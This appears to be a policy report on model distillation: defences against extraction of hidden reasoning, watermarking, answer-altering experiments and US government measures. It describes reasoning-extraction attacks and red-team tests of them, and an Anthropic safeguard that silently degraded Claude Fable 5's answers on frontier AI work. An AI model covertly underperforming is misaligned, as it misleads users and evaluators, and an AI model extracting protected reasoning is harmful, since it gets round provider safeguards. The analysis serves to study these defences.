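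OpenAI discovered a campaign of this kind that began on 1 July 2026. The people behind it moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and asked the model to write it out. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, though OpenAI doesn't count how many succeeded. OpenAI attributes the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a defence against this, in which the API checks that each piece of reasoning comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, or removes the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. The check applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. Some models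 also reject reasoning from an unrelated account, which makes transcripts less useful after Anthropic bans the account that collected them.

The check also covers Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. This partly addresses CNAS's concern that Anthropic can't see distillation there, because software can compare two versions of a conversation without anyone at Anthropic reading it.

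OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-6.2. It has also trained its models to decline requests for their reasoning, and it uses classifiers to check requests, answers and the instructions a model sends to outside tools, where reasoning can leak without appearing in the answer.

To measure the effect, OpenAI had six AI models try to extract reasoning, changing their approach as they went. They recovered reasoning from an earlier question 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with the defences it had at its September release, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

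This is a very large improvement, though the two models differ in more than their defences, so the test can't show which change mattered most. Determined people might also find methods that the attacking models didn't. A distiller that could keep enough accounts open to make a million attempts would still get 2,000 traces at a success rate of 0.2%.

### What Anthropic's 90 to 99% counts

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that early evidence pointed to a 90 to 99% cut in the data distillers were collecting. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's measure more narrowly, as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. 日本時事新聞 adds that the reduction refers to Anthropic's own platform.

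The figure therefore doesn't count accounts, exchanges or ordinary answers. If a distiller collected as many finished programs as before but none of Claude's reasoning, the figure would show a 100% cut. It also leaves out transcripts that developers buy from data vendors. Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices, so if distillers got better at hiding, the defences would look more successful than they are.

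A cut of this size could still leave a useful amount of data. Suppose Alibaba had obtained reasoning with all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it, which is certainly an overestimate. A 90% cut would leave about 15 million, and a 99% cut 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its six student models from R1.

At the earlier estimate of 21 cents per exchange, a distiller who now needs 10 to 100 exchanges to get one trace pays about $2 to $21 for it. That is still below the $50 assumed for an expert's worked solution, but at the upper end the saving is much smaller, and the distiller also has to keep replacing banned accounts. The defences probably do most to discourage labs that distil mainly to save money.

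### What the defences cost customers

Developers often have good reasons to edit earlier messages. A program that works on a task for hours may replace old messages with a summary to save money, or add new tools partway through. Such changes now cause errors or lose the model's earlier reasoning, which makes the next answer slower, more expensive and sometimes worse. Anthropic and OpenAI offer features for shortening conversations safely, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them.

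Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and the company has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. The error rate is low, but coding agents send many requests. If a task takes 50 legitimate requests and errors occur independently at a rate of 0.1%, about one task in 20 will have at least one request wrongly blocked. OpenAI's November document gives no error rate, according to 日本時事新聞.

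Anthropic has also lost what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who had paid for trillions of tokens. At the prices used earlier, a trillion tokens would cost about $21 million, so companies have a financial reason to do nothing, especially if they expect the distillers to move to a competitor. Moonshot reportedly switched to Google's and Meta's models after the defences improved.

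O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that hiding a model's reasoning is a safety risk. The first sign that an autonomous agent has stopped following instructions often appears in its reasoning, so hiding it can leave the agent running for longer before anyone notices. He accepts that a model's written reasoning isn't always reliable. He also points out that customers pay for the reasoning tokens.

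OpenAI was already showing customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, so the new defences mostly stop the full reasoning from leaking. A summary may be enough for a customer to spot an agent that has misunderstood its task, but it could omit the one sentence that reveals a serious problem. The companies can read the full reasoning, but they don't know what each customer wanted the agent to do. As a compromise, they could show the full reasoning to business customers whose identity they have checked, though this would help banks and hospitals more than independent developers.

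### Altering the answers

A company can also change its answers so that students learn less from them. Jiang tested nine defences of this kind on the Qwen models described earlier. Three used another model to paraphrase the teacher's answers to different degrees. Three made 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers plausible but wrong. Two cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the last removed the working.

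Jiang measured each defence by comparing the student's scores:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{\text{student's score with the defence}}{\text{student's score without it}}$$

A value of 1 means that the defence had no effect. Nine defences and three tests gave 27 values, of which 26 were between 0.93 and 1.03. Removing the working, as described earlier, lowered the mathematics score and gave the remaining value, 0.46.

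After the heaviest paraphrasing, the student solved 69.4% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% without any defence. The difference is eight problems out of 500 and is probably due to chance. Giving wrong answers to 30% of the prompts lowered the student's rating for conversation from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its programming score rose slightly. Even the lower rating is uncertain, because Jiang's judge was the model from which the student was made.

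A distiller who checked the answers would find many of the altered ones, but the experiment may underestimate how well these defences work in subjects where answers are hard to check, such as law.

Paying customers would suffer more than the distiller if a company altered answers for everyone. A 30% rate of deliberate errors would make a chatbot useless, and removing the steps behind its answers would annoy anyone trying to learn from it. These defences make sense only if the company can tell distillers from other customers, in which case it could usually close the distillers' accounts instead.

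### Fingerprints that show up later

Jiang recommends that companies consider methods other than altering answers, such as watermarking, which leaves a statistical pattern in a model's text. A watermark doesn't stop anyone from training on the answers, but it may help prove later that they did.

In a common version of watermarking, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before the model chooses each token, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, because most sentences have several acceptable wordings. A student model trained on enough of this text learns a weak form of the same bias.

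The company that holds the key can then collect $N$ tokens from the suspected student and count how many, $g$, are on the green lists. If the lists contain a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, an unrelated model should choose green tokens about $\gamma N$ times. The test measures how far the count is from that:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Even a weak preference for green tokens becomes strong evidence if the company tests enough text. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student chooses green tokens 52% of the time. In 1,000 tokens, that is 520 green tokens instead of the expected 500, and $z$ is about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high about one time in ten. In 10,000 tokens, $z$ is 4, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about three times in 100,000.

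A watermark in Claude's answers could strengthen Anthropic's least supported claim, that Alibaba and others used those answers to train finished models. But a model could pick up a trace of the watermark from the many Claude answers on the web, even if its developer never distilled Claude, and rewriting the answers weakens the watermark. Outsiders would also need a way to check the test without learning the watermark's secret key. A court would probably want an independent expert to run the test on several models, including some whose developers are known not to have distilled Claude.

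### Claude Fable 5's silent safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Customers could see when one of these three applied. A fourth safeguard invisibly reduced the quality of Fable's help with "frontier LLM development", such as designing systems to pre-train large language models or chips to run them. Anthropic described this safeguard in the model's 319-page system card.

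Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to weaken the answers by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or slightly retraining it. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It explained that recent models could speed up their own development, and that it didn't want to help the developers most willing to break its terms.

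The silent safeguard was thus aimed at people who used Claude to help engineer a competing model. Anthropic had a separate, visible safeguard for people who collected Claude's answers as training data. Both activities can breach the same terms, but only the second is distillation.

AI researchers objected that they would never know whether Fable had given them its best answer. An evaluator testing how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research might unknowingly test the weakened version and underestimate the model's abilities, which could be dangerous. A safety researcher might abandon a good idea because Fable had quietly written bad code for it. People also can't report a safeguard's mistakes if they don't know it has affected them.

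Anthropic changed the policy within two days of the release. In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), it said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Requests that triggered the safeguard would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and API customers would receive a reason. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them to find their limits, whereas it could target silent ones more narrowly and release them sooner. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

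Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspected distillation, so that the distillers would gain less. Anthropic had just apologised for doing something similar, though the agencies wanted companies to act on a customer's suspicious behaviour rather than the subject of the request. Independent evaluators could easily look suspicious, because they send large numbers of similar prompts and often try to get round safeguards.

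The agencies also report that Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". If so, an honest programmer whom the company suspects by mistake is much less likely than a distiller to notice a bad answer, and might put the altered code into a product. Jiang's results suggest that the company would gain little from altering its answers. Blocking the request openly tells distillers more about the company's defences, but it does much less harm when the company is wrong.

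### Government measures

Most American measures either rely on companies' cooperation or still need Congress to act. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, April | Calls foreign distillation a national security threat | Policy, with no penalties of its own |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Public list of offenders and possible sanctions | Approved in committee but not passed |
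| Open-source AI bill, September | Promotes American open models and publicises the risks of Chinese ones | Before Congress |
| Joint advisory, September | Recommends detection, altered answers and information sharing | Voluntary |
| Guidance bill, October | Federal guidance on distillation | Before Congress |
| Computing rule, November | Requires licences for large amounts of computing abroad | In force |

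The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) without opposition, according to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* ("US bill to prevent AI model theft raises concerns and could hinder innovation"). On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

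According to 何, the White House considers existing computer fraud and trade secret laws inadequate for large-scale distillation. That is hard to establish because no company or prosecutor has yet tried to use them. The laws seem inadequate against a developer who collects ordinary answers honestly, but whether that should be illegal is part of the dispute.

The October bill is more modest. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance could help smaller American providers, which can't afford Anthropic's defences but might have models worth distilling.

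### Sanctions and computing

Hansen also wants the Commerce Department to put Chinese labs that distil American models on its Entity List. American exporters need a licence to sell controlled technology to a company on the list, and the department usually refuses to grant one. OpenAI supports tighter controls on chips and a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign distillers.

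Zhipu's example suggests that adding a company to the Entity List wouldn't achieve much on its own. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, more than a year before the lab allegedly collected millions of exchanges with Claude. The lab already had no permission to use Claude, and it went through proxy accounts. Financial sanctions would be more serious for Alibaba, but they would also hurt its American investors and customers.

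The November rule on renting computing power abroad makes all of a lab's work harder, including training on Claude's answers, but it doesn't stop the lab from collecting them. The government can apply the rule without proving who distilled what, so it also restricts Chinese companies that have never distilled an American model.

### Talks with Beijing

In the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. Even a firm promise to do so might have covered very little, because ordinary chatbot answers probably belong to nobody. An agreement on false accounts, stolen payment cards and proxy services would be easier to apply. Beijing has its own reasons to want one, since it has warned citizens about proxy services and is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot.

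Public accusations make such an agreement harder. After the agencies' advisory in September, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures. China's restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 showed that it can do real damage to American industry. Sanctions on Alibaba could therefore harm the United States more than delaying the next Qwen model by a few weeks would help it.

### Information sharing and antitrust law

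Distillers who lose access to one company's models can move to another's, so the companies have good reason to warn each other. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that Google is working with them.

These companies are also competitors, so American antitrust law restricts what they can agree to do together. Telling a rival about an internet address used for fraud is unlikely to cause legal trouble. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from properly sharing technical information about cyber threats. Agreeing with that rival to refuse service to a named start-up is much riskier, because a court could see it as a boycott.

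The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies an explicit antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. But its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service, and the exemption doesn't cover boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. Companies can therefore use it more easily to share information about stolen API keys and false identities than about training on a chatbot's answers. Congress also let the Act lapse in October 2025 and revived it only temporarily the next month, so companies can't safely build a permanent system around it.

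Congress could write a new exemption for distillation. A careful one would let companies share evidence of fraud but require each to decide separately whom to ban, and would give banned customers a way to appeal. Without these safeguards, a small AI company that one provider wrongly accused could lose access to every leading model.

### Property rights, open models and competition

One objection to treating distillation as a security matter is that it could give AI companies control over text that copyright law leaves free. In *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, Johnson (2026) calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught". 何 reports criticism that the House bill relies too much on breaches of terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time.

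On 20 November, OpenAI changed its usage policies to forbid customers from using its models to write tasks, grade answers or select data for a model that would replace OpenAI's, even when they do so for someone else. OpenAI is entitled to set such conditions, and the new wording closes loopholes. But if federal sanctions depended on breaches of terms, OpenAI would have extended them to new conduct that day without a vote in Congress.

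Supporters of the bill can reply that its purpose is to punish foreign campaigns, not American students. Hansen's main argument for it is that a longer lead over China would give American companies more time to develop AI safely. Congress could also limit the bill to foreign companies. That would protect Americans from sanctions but not from lawsuits based on the same definition, which Sokhansanj fears companies would file.

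If sanctions or public lists made Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use, American universities and small companies would lose some of the best free models for training their own. The September bill could offset this by promoting American alternatives, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports. But American open models such as Olmo are also trained on closed models' answers, so strictly enforcing the terms of service of closed models would make it harder to build the models the bill is meant to promote.

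The safety argument for countermeasures is stronger for the most capable open-weight models. If a model can help people attack hospitals, delaying its release may justify some inconvenience to researchers. But that argument applies equally to dangerous open-weight models made without distillation, so a rule based on a model's tested abilities would fit it better than one based on the source of the training data.

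Researchers also need to study distillation and the defences against it. An outside expert can test whether GPT-6.2's reasoning is protected only by trying to extract it, which OpenAI now expressly forbids. 何 reports a proposal to amend the House bill to protect open-source development and safety research. Companies could give approved researchers written permission without waiting for Congress, but they would then be choosing who examines their claims.

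Sokhansanj warns that restricting distillation could also entrench the leading AI companies. They can freely distil their own largest models, an option that a start-up without a large model doesn't have. Fable 5's restriction on frontier development went further, since it limited the help competitors could get even if they never trained on its answers.

The main reply is that frontier models cost billions of dollars, and fewer companies will pay to build them if rivals can copy the results cheaply. One sponsor of the October bill told CyberScoop that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. This is a reasonable argument for letting companies protect their models' reasoning and refuse customers, but a weaker one for federal penalties, because several American companies kept investing heavily throughout the distillation campaigns.

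### Measures aimed at fraudulent access

何 reports that critics of the House bill propose replacing its definition with one that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities.

| Conduct | Rule against breaching terms | Rule against fraud and systematic extraction |
|---|---|---|
| A lab collects millions of answers through false accounts | Covered | Covered |
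| A company openly buys answers and trains a rival chatbot | Covered | Not covered |
| A student trains a small general chatbot on a few thousand answers | Covered | Not covered |
| A lab buys transcripts from a data vendor | Uncertain | Uncertain, and likely to depend on what it knew |
| A developer trains on an open-weight model under its licence | Not covered | Not covered |

The narrower rule covers most of the conduct Anthropic has described and leaves out most of the cases that worry academics and small companies. It doesn't require Congress to decide who owns a chatbot's answers. It would also make the companies' other defences more useful, because a lab that can't use false accounts has to buy access under its own name, and the company can then refuse to sell to it.

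The critics also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence whenever it puts a company on the bill's list of offenders. The agencies' September advisory contained impossible dates, which shows why a summary is needed. Without one, a company such as StepFun, which the agencies accused but Anthropic did not, would have little chance to answer the charge.

For the narrower rule to work, the government would have to pursue the businesses that supply access as well as the labs that buy it. Many are outside the United States, so one recommendation, reported by 何, is to agree on common rules with allies such as Britain, Japan, Canada and France. Prosecutors could begin with the theft of payment cards and API keys, which is already illegal in all of those countries.

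Neither the narrower rule nor Sokhansanj's proposal to rely on computer fraud law would stop a Chinese lab from training on an open-weight model's answers, or on answers that an honest customer collected and passed on. Filters that block dangerous answers for everyone would help in these cases, but only if all the leading companies used them.
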